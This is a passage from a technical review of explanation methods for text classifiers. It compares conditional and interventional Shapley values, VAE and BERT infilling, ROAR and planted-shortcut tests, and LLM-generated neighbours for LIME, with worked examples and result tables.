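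They conclude that explanations should be true to the model in most applications, since the aim is usually to explain the model. For example, someone debugging a text classifier needs to know that "Francisco" alone triggers the label. But someone studying which words signal a complaint in reviews would learn more from conditional values.

Chen and colleagues also suggest describing inputs by independent factors, for which the two kinds of value are equal. The latent dimensions of a VAE could serve as these factors, because the prior treats them as independent. But an attribution to a single latent dimension would mean little to readers, as is the case with the rules in xSPELLS's decision trees.

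### Estimating conditional values with a VAE

Conditional values require a way to fill in the missing features for every combination of known ones. There are usually too many combinations to train a separate model for each. Frye and colleagues instead trained one VAE with an additional network, the masked encoder, which receives only the known features. It learns to predict the region of the latent space that the ordinary encoder would choose after seeing the complete input. The main part of the training objective is

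$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\bigl[\log p(x|z)\bigr] - \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(z|x)\,\|\,r(z|x_S)\bigr)$$

where $q$ is the ordinary encoder, $p$ the decoder and $r$ the masked encoder. Training hides random sets of features. To explain a prediction, the masked encoder turns the known features into a distribution over latent vectors, and the decoder turns samples from it into possible values for the missing features.

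Frye and colleagues compared this VAE with a simpler solution, a neural network that learns to predict the black box's output directly from the known features. The table shows the mean squared difference between these estimates and the output for the complete input. "Splicing" means interventional sampling.

| Dataset | Splicing | VAE | Direct prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 |
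| abalone (sea snails) | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 |
| census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 |
| handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 |

On all four datasets, the VAE beat splicing and direct prediction beat the VAE. For the drug data, the lowest achievable error was 0.0436, so the VAE removed about half of the avoidable error and direct prediction removed nearly all of it. Direct prediction also needed about a tenth as many queries to the black box for equally precise results. The VAE's advantage is that it can be used to explain any number of models for the same data, whereas the direct prediction network must be retrained for each model.

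Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2021), in *Using Shapley Values and Variational Autoencoders to Explain Predictive Models*, used a similar VAE whose decoder generates only the missing features. They drew 250 completions for each combination and measured the average error on simulated data, for which they could compute the true conditional values. For a random forest with five moderately correlated features, the errors were:

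| Training examples | Interventional sampling | Gaussian model | VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.097 | 0.053 | 0.049 |
| 1,000 | 0.110 | 0.042 | 0.026 |
| 5,000 | 0.116 | 0.043 | 0.024 |

These errors measure how well each method estimates conditional values, but they don't show whether conditional values are the right ones to use. The VAE's advantage depended on how correlated the features were. In a test with four features, some of them categorical, and 1,000 training examples, the VAE's error was 0.077 when the features were independent, compared with 0.029 for interventional sampling. At a correlation of 0.9, the VAE's error was 0.063, compared with 0.648 for interventional sampling.

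With 250 features and 10,000 examples, the standard VAE had an error of 0.518, compared with 0.147 for the best statistical method. Olsen and colleagues reduced the VAE's error to 0.184 by training it only on the combinations that the Shapley calculation would use. With 25,000 examples, this version narrowly beat the statistical methods. It took about ten hours of processor time to produce 100 explanations, and eight of those hours were for training. The Gaussian model took 80 minutes.

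The sentence VAEs in SOCRAT and xSPELLS do not estimate conditional values in this way because they can't hold a chosen set of words fixed. Infilling comes closer. For example, input marginalisation averages a classifier's output over likely replacements for a word. Even with infilling, conditional values are harder to estimate for text than for most tables because each position can hold thousands of different words.

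### Can the two sides meet?

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) offers a compromise. It fills in features as the interventional method does, but counts only inputs from a set $\mathcal{Z}$ of realistic ones:

$$v(S) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\,\mathbb{1}(X \in \mathcal{Z}) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr]}{\mathbb{P}\bigl(X \in \mathcal{Z} \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr)}$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for a realistic input and 0 otherwise. Applied to the two invented collections, this definition gives the following values for "Francisco" and "San":

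| Value function | The words always occur together | Some texts contain "San Diego" |
|---|---|---|
| interventional | 1/2 and 0 | 3/4 and 0 |
| conditional | 1/4 and 1/4 | 5/8 and 1/8 |
| restricted interventional | 1/4 and 1/4 | 3/4 and 0 |

The compromise works in the second collection because "San Diego" appears in realistic texts that contain "San" but not "Francisco". In the first collection, no realistic text contains one word without the other, so no method limited to realistic texts can show which one the classifier uses.

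Another approach considers which features cause which in the world. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) measures a feature's total effect on the prediction, including its effect through other features. In the two-feature example, suppose $x_1$ causes $x_2$. Forcing $x_2$ to 1 then leaves $x_1$ unchanged, so $x_1$ gets 1/2 and $x_2$ gets 0. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, forcing $x_2$ to 1 also makes $x_1$ equal 1, and each feature gets 1/4. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) argues that interventional values miss indirect effects and that conditional values can give credit in the wrong causal direction. It proposes intervening on the links between features instead. Such methods need a causal graph, and it is unclear what that would be for the words of a sentence.

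Recent work has narrowed the dispute mainly by treating the two values as answers to different questions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends interventional values for debugging and conditional ones for measuring how informative a feature is, much as Chen and colleagues did. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (2024) distinguishes between the predictive power due to features acting together in the model and that due to their correlation in the data.

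Practice remains divided between conditional and interventional Shapley values. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls conditional values standard and estimates them with pretrained models for tables, a newer alternative to VAEs. But *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent versions of the popular TreeSHAP software use interventional values by default. The paper also provides confidence intervals for conditional importance, which existing software lacked.

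The choice may matter less than the debate suggests for people who use explanations to make decisions. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) showed eight kinds of Shapley value to 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, over 3,735 case reviews. None reliably made their decisions more accurate. Compared with no explanation, conditional values raised the odds of reporting higher confidence by 58%, while the odds of a correct decision stayed almost the same. Interventional values raised the odds of reporting higher confidence by only 11%, which could be due to chance. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues computed the conditional values by giving more weight to similar cases, not with a VAE, and they caution that results may differ for language.

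## Do realistic replacements give better explanations than deletion?

Researchers have tested this most directly with masked language models such as BERT. Unlike a variational autoencoder (VAE), these models can replace one word and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged.

### Averaging over plausible words

Input marginalisation, which Kim, Yi and colleagues introduced in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020), hides one word and asks BERT which words could stand in its place. It then averages the black box's output over these candidates, weighted by their probability:

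$$\bar f_{-i} = \sum_{w} p(w \mid x_{-i})\, f(x_{-i}, w)$$

Here $x_{-i}$ is the sentence without word $i$, $p(w \mid x_{-i})$ is BERT's probability for candidate $w$, and $f(x_{-i}, w)$ is the black box's output with $w$ in the gap. The word's score is the difference between the original output and this average.

Suppose a classifier gives "the desserts were very bland" a 0.95 probability of being negative, and BERT suggests three words for the last position:

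| Candidate | BERT's probability | Probability of "negative" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.030 |
| sweet | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| bland | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

The average is 0.155, so "bland" scores 0.95 − 0.155 = 0.795. Kim and colleagues express the difference in log-odds, $\log_2(p/(1-p))$, which gives about 6.7.

BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 entries. Kim and colleagues ignored candidates with a probability below 1 in 100,000, which left 791 per position on average and barely changed the scores. A 20-word sentence then takes about 16,000 queries, compared with 20 for deleting each word once.

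Harbecke and Alt published nearly the same idea in the same year. Their method, OLM, draws 100 replacements from BERT for each word and scores the word by the plain difference in probabilities. In one example, a RoBERTa classifier correctly rated "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending" as negative. The rating stayed negative when "cold" or "old" replaced "forced", but the probability of "negative" fell below 0.001 with "warm" or "beautiful". OLM therefore gives "forced" a high score, while deletion gives it a low one because the remaining words are still negative. The replacements also reveal a probable flaw in the classifier, since most readers would still take "warm, familiar and thoroughly condescending" as a complaint.

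Harbecke and Alt argued for OLM on theoretical grounds but did not test whether its scores were more faithful than deletion's. They noted that there was no general way to evaluate explanations.

### The first evidence for infilling

Kim and colleagues did run such a test. They replaced a sentence's highest-scoring words one at a time with words drawn from BERT, until 20% of the words had changed, and measured the area under the classifier's confidence curve. A smaller area means confidence fell faster, which suggests the explanation identified the words that mattered to the classifier. Across 700 film-review sentences, the area was 0.497 for input marginalisation, 0.517 for the unknown-word token and 0.528 for zero vectors. The test did not include plain deletion.

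They also used the dataset's sentiment tags for single words. Neutral words had an average score of 0.053 with input marginalisation and 0.175 with zero vectors. For example, replacing the second comma in "It's also, clearly, great fun" with a padding token lowered the probability of "positive" from 0.979 to 0.890, so the comma seemed to matter. The probability of "positive" was 0.977 with "a" in its place and 0.457 with "not", but BERT assigned "not" a low probability there, so it had little influence on the average.

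With realistic replacements, the ten highest-scoring words in positive reviews included 72% of the words tagged as positive, compared with 64% when words were replaced with zero vectors. This is a lenient test because the sentences average about 20 words, so ten words picked at random would include about half of the tagged words.

The scores also depended on the generator. When Kim and colleagues trained the generator, BERT, further on film reviews and kept the classifier the same, the score of "film" in one sentence fell from 0.256 to 0.007, and that of "movie" from 0.631 to 0.321.

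### When the test repeats the method

In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) reproduced these results and added the missing comparison with deletion. They ran the test once with BERT replacing the top words, as Kim and colleagues had done, and once with the top words deleted. Lower values are better.

| Dataset and language model | Test | Input marginalisation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
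| film reviews, BERT | infills | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| film reviews, BERT | deletes | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| e-SNLI, BERT | infills | 0.282 | 0.333 |
| e-SNLI, BERT | deletes | 0.391 | 0.251 |
| film reviews, RoBERTa | infills | 0.480 | 0.500 |
| film reviews, RoBERTa | deletes | 0.498 | 0.442 |

The method that matched the test scored best in every comparison. This is partly true by construction, because leave-one-out ranks words by how much deleting each one lowers the output, and a deletion test starts by deleting the top-ranked word. If a classifier's confidence drops whenever a sentence lacks its verb, deleting the verb causes the same drop in both the explanation and the test, so the test seems to confirm the explanation.

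Pham and colleagues point out that sufficiency and comprehensiveness have the same bias. An explanation method can even optimise the test score directly. Hase and colleagues tried random sets of words and kept the set with the best sufficiency score, which beat LIME in 9 of 10 comparisons using a similar amount of computation. A more systematic search did even better, beating LIME's comprehensiveness by up to 20.8 points. Hase and colleagues consider this legitimate if the model has trained on shortened texts, because the test then defines what a good explanation is. But a high score is then no longer independent evidence that the explanation is good.

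*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness so that scores must predict the effect of a change to the input, and masking counts as a valid change only if the model was trained on masked text. This requirement addresses the problem of unfamiliar input, but explanations based on masking still have an advantage when the test also masks words. That advantage may partly explain why they did best in Madsen and colleagues' 2023 test of RoBERTa, which masked words.

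*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) addresses another source of unfairness. The same test can remove different amounts of information for different attribution methods, depending on how their scores are distributed, so the paper adjusts the results for the expected information loss.

### Removing words and retraining

ROAR (remove and retrain) is meant to separate the effects of missing information from those of unfamiliar input. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) developed it for images in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. For every training and test example, ROAR removes the features that an explanation ranks highest. It then trains a new model on what remains and measures that model's accuracy. If the explanation is good, removing these features should reduce accuracy more than removing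 random ones.

When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs with a constant colour, a network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. Retraining on such images raised accuracy to 63.5%, so most of the loss had come from the unfamiliar input.

Pham and colleagues applied ROAR to film reviews. The table shows the average accuracy of five retrained classifiers, which was 92.6% with all words present. Lower accuracy again means better explanations.

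| Share of words deleted | Chosen by deletion scores | Chosen by input marginalisation | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74.6% | 76.2% | 89.2% |
| 20% | 68.9% | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| 30% | 67.9% | 66.5% | 85.6% |

Both methods clearly find informative words. In a second version, BERT replaced the top words, and the two methods came within 0.6 percentage points of each other at every level. Only one of the six differences was statistically significant, in favour of deletion at 10%. The fairest reading is that the methods tied, since six independent tests of equally good methods would produce at least one significant difference by chance about a quarter of the time.

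Low accuracy in ROAR mainly shows that the removed words carried information about the label. It does not prove that the explanation is faithful to the original classifier, because ROAR tests new classifiers. For example, an explanation that marked every word found in a dictionary of opinion words would probably do well on film reviews without querying the original classifier.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, showed a similar problem with images. Blurring an explanation cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. Blurred explanations mark connected patches, and removing these destroys more of the picture than removing scattered pixels. They did not test text, where the nearest equivalent might be an explanation that marks whole phrases.

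ROAR can also miss a faithful explanation when the text is redundant. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." If the classifier relies on "great", an explanation that identifies that word is faithful. But a classifier retrained after "great" is removed can use "liked" instead, so its accuracy doesn't fall. The paper's solution, Recursive ROAR, removes some words, retrains the model, computes new explanations and repeats. On a set of long medical records, only this version showed that gradient-based explanations were faithful. Across eight datasets and two types of model, no explanation method was consistently best.

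Madsen and colleagues (2023) add that retraining leaks the correct label. An explanation of a negative review ranks its complaints highest, so removing them from "flat, but with a revelatory performance" leaves only the praise, still labeled "negative". The retrained classifier may learn that leftover praise indicates a negative review.

### Agreement with human highlights

Pham and colleagues also compared the explanations with words that people had marked as important. They turned each method's scores into highlights, using the cut-off that suited that method best. They then calculated F1, which combines the share of highlighted words that people had marked with the share of marked words that the method highlighted.

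| Dataset | Input marginalisation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| film reviews | 0.519 | 0.534 |
| e-SNLI, words marked by at least three people | 0.457 | 0.521 |
| MultiRC | 0.093 | 0.232 |

The large gap on MultiRC, a dataset of questions about paragraphs, is hard to interpret. People marked whole sentences in this dataset, so a method that highlights few words must miss most of what they marked. People marked 16% of the words, while input marginalisation highlighted 6% and deletion 27%.

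Agreement with human highlights measures plausibility, so an explanation that correctly reports the newsgroup classifier's reliance on "Posting" would score poorly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that methods that do well in tests on the model often miss the words that people mark. The highlights therefore give no reason to prefer infilling, but they don't show that deletion is more faithful.

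### When BERT restores the original word

Pham and colleagues trace the weak results of input marginalisation partly to BERT's accuracy. BERT often predicts the very word that it is supposed to replace. If it gives the original word a probability of $p$, and the average output over the other candidates is $m$, the score in probabilities becomes

$$f(x) - \bigl[p\,f(x) + (1-p)\,m\bigr] = (1-p)\,\bigl(f(x) - m\bigr)$$

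The more predictable a word is, the smaller its score. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997. Its score therefore cannot exceed 0.0003, however much the classifier relies on the word.

BERT ranked the original word first for 49% of the words in film reviews, 59% in e-SNLI and 65% in MultiRC. In these cases, it gave the original word an average probability between 0.81 and 0.86, which limits the scores to less than 0.2. Kim and colleagues' log-odds reduce this effect but don't remove it. If the classifier returns 0.99 with the original word and 0.01 with any other, the score is 13.3 when BERT gives the original word a probability of 0, but 4.5 when the probability is 0.82.

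A score near zero for "hot" is defensible because the word adds almost nothing to "air balloons". But "air" and "balloons" are just as predictable from their neighbours, so all three words get scores near zero and the phrase seems irrelevant even if it decides the prediction. Excluding the original word from the average would not help much, because the next candidate for "hot" is "compressed", with a probability of 0.0001, so the replacements would again be unnatural. Pham and colleagues suggest scoring phrases instead. Kim and colleagues' formula allows this, since BERT can fill the first gap and then predict the next word given that one.

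Pham and colleagues also replaced the classifier's last layer with random numbers, which should change an explanation completely. On film reviews, 71% of the deletion scores changed sign, compared with 62% for input marginalisation. The scores of "hot", "air" and "balloons" stayed near zero through three such changes. Small scores naturally change less, but this doesn't explain the whole difference. On e-SNLI, deletion scores changed by 0.26 and input marginalisation scores by only 0.16, even though the two methods' scores were equally large on average.

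### Replacing many words at once

The other explanation for the tie is that deleting a single word does little harm to the classifiers' performance. It lowered their accuracy by 3.5 percentage points on film reviews, 4.9 on e-SNLI and 1.1 on MultiRC. This evidence is only partly convincing, because deleting a word can change a predicted probability considerably without changing the label, and attributions depend on those changes in probability.

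Accuracy fell by 16 to 26 points on LIME's shortened texts. Some of this loss is unavoidable because the missing words carry information. Still, realistic replacements have much more room to help here, so Pham and colleagues also built a version of LIME in which BERT fills every gap with the most probable word.

This version did better than ordinary LIME in all nine ROAR comparisons on film reviews. The comparisons varied the share of words removed (10%, 20% or 30%) and whether those words were deleted or replaced using one of two versions of BERT. The retrained classifiers were 0.1 to 6.6 points less accurate with the new explanations than with LIME's, and lower accuracy in ROAR means the explanation was better at identifying the words the classifier needs.

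The largest gap may exaggerate the benefit. When the share of words deleted according to ordinary LIME rose from 20% to 30%, accuracy rose from 75.3% to 77.5%, even though the classifiers had less text. Label leakage could explain this increase. Excluding the largest gap, the advantage is at most 4.0 points. Agreement with human highlights did not improve, with an F1 of 0.557 compared with 0.568 for ordinary LIME.

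These experiments used BERT-based classifiers trained for each task. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's results for Gemma suggest that deletion may do more harm to models trained to follow general instructions. In 2026, Mihaila and colleagues reported that controlled infilling by a large language model made explanations more stable and plausible.

The best replacement may also depend on the model being explained. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024) compared several ways of changing a text and found none that worked equally well for all detectors. Infilling has a drawback here because it inserts machine-generated words into a text whose origin the detector is meant to identify.

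### Consequences for autoencoders

A VAE usually changes several words at once, as LIME does, so the comparison with LIME is more relevant to VAEs than the tie between single-word methods. But BERT replaces only the words LIME removes, while a VAE may also change the words LIME keeps. The gain Pham and colleagues measured with BERT therefore doesn't show that a VAE would improve LIME.

Input marginalisation counts a restored word as removed. SOCRAT avoids this problem because it counts a word as present if the VAE reproduces it.

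The published tests of autoencoder-based explanations also depend on the methods they evaluate. Cai and colleagues' test combines deletion, which favours LIME, with the insertion of outside words, which favours XPROA. Lampridis and colleagues measured the fidelity of xSPELLS on the same sentences they had used to fit its decision tree. Running each test with both deletion and infilling would be more informative, because it would show whether the ranking of the methods stays the same.

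### Planting the right answer

Researchers can avoid the circularity if they know in advance which words a classifier uses. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did this by planting shortcuts in the training data. They copied some examples, inserted artificial words such as "#0" or "#1" at random positions and set the label to match. In harder versions, the label depended on whether two artificial words were both present, or on their order.

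The classifiers learned these rules almost perfectly, correctly labelling at least 99.7% of new texts that contained shortcuts. Classifiers trained on the original data got 50% right, no better than guessing. The planted words must therefore be the most important ones, so a faithful explanation should rank them first. The table shows the share of planted words that reached the top of the ranking for BERT classifiers, averaged over film-review sentences, longer reviews and Wikipedia comments.

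| Method | One word | Word that needs another | Two words in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME with deletion | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| LIME with mask token | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| LIME with unknown-word token | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| size of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The unknown-word token did best among the versions of LIME. Bastings and colleagues suggest that this is because it appeared during the classifiers' training on the task, while the mask token did not. This supports the view that familiar input makes explanations more faithful, although each result comes from a single training run. For an LSTM, an older type of network that reads words in order, deletion and the unknown-word token both averaged 0.85. The score for gradient size fell to 0.61, so the best method for one type of network can be a poor choice for another.

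Bastings and colleagues did not test infilling, and artificial words such as "#0" would make the comparison unfair. When BERT fills the gap left by "hot" in "hot air balloons", it restores the word and so shrinks its score. It would hardly ever suggest "#0", so the planted word's score would not shrink this way. A VAE with a fixed vocabulary has the opposite problem, because none of its variants would keep "#0" unless someone added the word and trained the VAE on it.

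Bastings and colleagues note that ordinary words can also serve as shortcuts if no example in the data contradicts the rule. Planting some of these words in predictable positions and others in surprising ones would show how much restoring the original words harms infilling.

Even well-designed tests with planted shortcuts have limits. Madsen and colleagues (2021) consider these tests more valid than the others they reviewed, apart from ROAR, but warn that a model may behave very differently on texts without the shortcuts. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) criticises earlier studies for planting only extreme shortcuts and introduces a dataset with milder ones whose effect on the classifier is known.

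## Are large language models better generators than variational autoencoders?

BERT can fill gaps in a sentence but can't follow instructions about how to fill them. Large language models can, so a user can ask for a rewrite that keeps certain words or turns a complaint into praise. A variational autoencoder (VAE) must first be trained on similar texts, and it cannot keep chosen words fixed. Researchers have built two versions of LIME that use a large language model, and they differ mainly in how much freedom they give it.

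### Free paraphrase

Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues (2025), in *LLiMe*, object that LIME's neighbours contain only words from the original text. These neighbours may miss the decision boundary or include very few texts with another label, and the explanation can only show the effect of removing words. In LLiMe, a language model writes the neighbours instead and can use new words. The classifier's predictions guide the generation so that every class appears. LLiMe also returns the edits that would change the prediction most. XPROA was designed with similar aims but needs a trained autoencoder.

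Angiulli and colleagues tested an earlier version in *Large Language Models-Based Local Explanations of Text Classifiers* (2025), and it beat well-known competitors on three measures, including comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The result is encouraging because these two measures are computed by deleting words, which should favour explanations based on deletion.

However, a free paraphrase of "the desserts were very bland" may replace nearly every word at once, which leaves a linear model with little information about each word's effect.

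### Filling fixed gaps

In LIME-LLM, Mihaila and colleagues use a language model to write the replacement words but not to choose which words to replace. The method first chooses a binary mask, as LIME does, and never repeats one. The model then fills the gaps once and must copy every other word exactly.

The prompt asks for equal numbers of neutral infills, which should preserve the classifier's original label, and boundary infills, which should push the prediction towards a different label. Language models tend to replace "terrible" with "poor" when "great" is needed, so the prompt forbids synonyms for important words in boundary infills. Boundary masks also favour words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words, because the language model could hardly reverse the label without changing them.

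The classifier labels all the texts, and LIME-LLM fits a linear model to the masks. Each text's weight is the average of two similarities to the original, one based on shared words and one on sentence embeddings.

The following invented example compares free paraphrases with fixed gaps. The classifier gives the original review a 0.95 probability of being negative.

| Method | Text | Mask | Probability of "negative" |
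|---|---|---|---|
| free paraphrase | the sweets had almost no taste | 1 0 0 0 0 | 0.93 |
| free paraphrase | the cakes turned out delicious | 1 0 0 0 0 | 0.04 |
| fixed gap | the cakes were very bland | 1 0 1 1 1 | 0.95 |
| fixed gap | the desserts were quite bland | 1 1 1 0 1 | 0.94 |
| fixed gap | the desserts were very good | 1 1 1 1 0 | 0.05 |

The two paraphrases have the same mask but opposite labels. A linear model given only the masks can at best predict the average, 0.485, for both, and it has no basis for dividing the effect among the four lost words. The texts with fixed gaps each change one word, so the fall of 0.90 can be attributed to "bland".

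A linear model could also include the new words, as XPROA's does. But Mihaila and colleagues cite a recommendation of about 30 samples for LLiMe, and 30 paraphrases can easily introduce more than 30 new words. Many different sets of coefficients would then fit the data perfectly.

### What the requested label does to the scores

The mask determines which words change, but the score also depends on what replaces them. Filling the last gap with "tasteless" instead of "good" would leave the probability near 0.95. LIME-LLM never uses the same mask twice, so its regression never includes two different scores for one mask.

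If a share $b$ of the infills for a word are boundary infills, the word's score is roughly

$$b\,\Delta_{\text{boundary}} + (1-b)\,\Delta_{\text{neutral}}$$

where each $\Delta$ is the average fall in probability after that kind of infill. Suppose the classifier responds to changes in two words as follows:

| Word | Neutral infill | Fall | Boundary infill | Fall | Score if $b$ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
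| bland | tasteless | 0.00 | good | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| were | are | 0.00 | weren't | 0.75 | 0.38 |

"Were" scores nearly as high as "bland", although few people would write "weren't" there and input marginalisation would give that replacement little weight. If every mask that hides "bland" is used for boundary infills and every mask that hides "were" is used for neutral ones, the scores become 0.90 for "bland" and 0 for "were". The classifier is unchanged, so the difference comes from a prior judgement about which words matter, which is what the explanation was supposed to find out.

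The regression uses the classifier's actual output, not the label requested in the prompt. If the classifier doesn't use "bland", replacing it with "good" doesn't change the output, and the word correctly scores zero. A word's influence is more likely to be missed when nobody expects the word to matter, such as "sausage" in XPROA's restaurant example, because nothing steers a language model towards replacements that would reveal it.

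A large language model may also fail to change a text's label when asked to. McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, compared five ways of changing a BERT classifier's prediction. Methods based on large language models produced the most natural texts but often didn't change the label. Established methods that replace words using the classifier's internals changed it more often.

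### The test against human highlights

Mihaila and colleagues tested LIME-LLM on 150 texts, 50 each from SST-2, CoLA and HateXplain, a collection of social media posts labelled by people as hateful, offensive or normal. The black boxes were BERT classifiers, which had labelled all the texts correctly. Half the SST-2 sentences were positive and half negative, but all the CoLA sentences were unacceptable and all the HateXplain posts were hateful or offensive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 variants of each text.

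They used two measures to compare each method's scores with words that people had highlighted. ROC-AUC is the probability that a highlighted word scores higher than an unhighlighted one, so random scoring gets 0.5. PR-AUC summarises how many of the top-ranked words are highlighted, and random scoring gets roughly the share of all words that are highlighted.

| Method | SST-2 ROC | SST-2 PR | HateXplain ROC | HateXplain PR | CoLA ROC | CoLA PR |
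|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.366 | 0.336 | 0.234 | 0.255 | 0.210 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.529 | 0.455 | 0.521 | 0.415 | 0.544 | 0.393 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.483 | 0.579 | 0.491 | 0.540 | 0.402 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.299 | 0.480 | 0.312 | 0.391 | 0.261 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.425 | 0.627 | 0.485 | 0.598 | 0.457 |

Partition SHAP, the SHAP library's default for text, removes groups of tokens. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients between a baseline and the real input, so it needs access to the classifier's internals.

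LIME-LLM has the best ROC score on every dataset but the best PR score only on CoLA. On SST-2, even Partition SHAP has a better PR score. Mihaila and colleagues suggest that rewriting spreads importance over whole phrases, while people often highlight single words.

Some of the gaps are too small to mean much. If the ROC score varies between texts with a standard deviation of 0.25, an average over 50 texts has a standard error of about 0.035, twice the gap between LIME-LLM and Integrated Gradients on SST-2. The results table gives a range over repeated runs only for LIME, so it doesn't show how much LIME-LLM's scores vary when the language model writes new texts.

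The choice of language model also matters. With GPT-4.1, LIME-LLM's ROC score fell to 0.578 on SST-2 and 0.550 on HateXplain. With Gemini 3 Flash, it rose to 0.659 on HateXplain but fell to 0.544 on CoLA, level with Partition SHAP. These differences resemble XPROA's sensitivity to its autoencoder. However, every version of LIME-LLM scored higher than LIME.

LLiMe produced no valid explanation for 43 of the 50 HateXplain posts (86%). Mihaila and colleagues think safety filters probably blocked the paraphrases. If the score of 0.480 includes only successful explanations, it is based on seven posts. LIME-LLM could also run into refusals, because its neutral infills must keep the original label, which requires the model to write hateful text.

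### Why did LIME score so far below chance?

Mihaila and colleagues report that LIME-LLM improves on LIME's ROC score by 34% on SST-2, 87% on HateXplain and 135% on CoLA. The CoLA figure is relative to a LIME score of 0.255, meaning LIME ranked words people had not highlighted above highlighted ones about three times out of four. The 95% confidence interval over 30 runs was ±0.002, so chance in sampling the masks does not explain the low score.

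The argument that broken sentences give no signal about grammar doesn't fully explain LIME's scores. Scores without any signal would land near 0.5, and Partition SHAP, which also removes tokens, scored 0.544. Something must have pushed LIME's scores systematically in the wrong direction.

One possibility is that LIME explained the wrong class. Its software explains class 1 unless the user chooses another. In the usual numbering, class 1 means "acceptable" in CoLA and "normal" in HateXplain, and the test contained no texts from either class. A word that makes a sentence unacceptable would then get a negative score and rank last. SST-2 had equal numbers of both classes. If LIME's true ROC score is $a$ for both, the average would be

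$$\tfrac12 a + \tfrac12(1-a) = \tfrac12$$

whatever the value of $a$, and LIME's reported score was 0.510. This explanation fits all three datasets, but it is only an inference. Running LIME again for the predicted class would settle the matter.

If LIME's ranking was reversed, correcting it would give ROC scores of about 0.745 on CoLA and 0.664 on HateXplain, both better than LIME-LLM's. Until someone checks this, Partition SHAP is a safer baseline. LIME-LLM beats Partition SHAP by 0.152 on SST-2, 0.106 on HateXplain and 0.054 on CoLA.

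LLiMe also scored below 0.5 on all three datasets. Mihaila and colleagues blame paraphrases that change several things at once. Such paraphrases would make the scores noisy, but noise alone should not make them worse than random.

### Could the language model have guessed the highlights?

Agreement with human highlights measures plausibility, and a language model can already identify the words people find important. In their preparations, Mihaila and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to label texts and highlight the words that justified each label. Its highlights matched human ones with an F1 of 0.66 on SST-2 and 0.88 on CoLA, without querying the BERT classifiers. A method that ignored the classifiers and returned these highlights would probably do well in the test.

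The highlights may not be independent of language models. Mihaila and colleagues write that two people labelled the SST-2 and CoLA test sentences independently, but their appendix says these people verified highlights that a language model had generated. If so, the test partly measures how well texts written by one Claude model agree with highlights suggested by another. People made HateXplain's highlights, and on that dataset Gemini 3 Flash was a better generator than Claude. With only three datasets, this pattern may be a coincidence.

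Using only correctly classified texts makes the problem worse because it excludes the classifier's mistakes, where a faithful explanation is most likely to disagree with human highlights.

A planted shortcut, such as treating the word "Tuesday" as a sign of a complaint, would be a better test because a language model could not predict it.

### Are twenty texts enough?

Mihaila and colleagues found that 20 variants were enough, but warn that they tested only short texts. Even for a 20-word sentence, about the average length in SST-2, a linear model with one coefficient per word and a constant has 21 unknowns, which 20 variants cannot determine. LIME-LLM gets an answer by adding a penalty that favours simple solutions, but the penalty cannot supply the missing evidence.

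With 20 texts, there is considerable uncertainty in even a single word's score. If the classifier outputs 0.05 for half of the variants and 0.95 for the other half, its outputs have a standard deviation of 0.45. If half of the texts keep a given word and the effects of other words are treated as noise, the standard error of that word's score is about 0.20, compared with 0.045 for 400 texts. Twenty well-chosen texts may identify one dominant word but will rarely be enough to rank the others.

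Generating more texts is slow. Each explanation used one call to Claude with about 2,650 tokens of input and output and took 23 seconds on average. LLiMe needed about 24 calls and four and a half minutes per text. By comparison, XPROA took 4 to 17 seconds per text in Cai and colleagues' experiments.

### What a VAE still offers

No published study appears to compare a VAE directly with a large language model as the generator for such explanations. Mihaila and colleagues discuss xSPELLS and XPROA but did not test them. Their experiment and Cai and colleagues' both included LIME, but the LIME results cannot be used to compare the two kinds of generator indirectly, because one experiment measured agreement with people and the other measured drops in the classifier's confidence.

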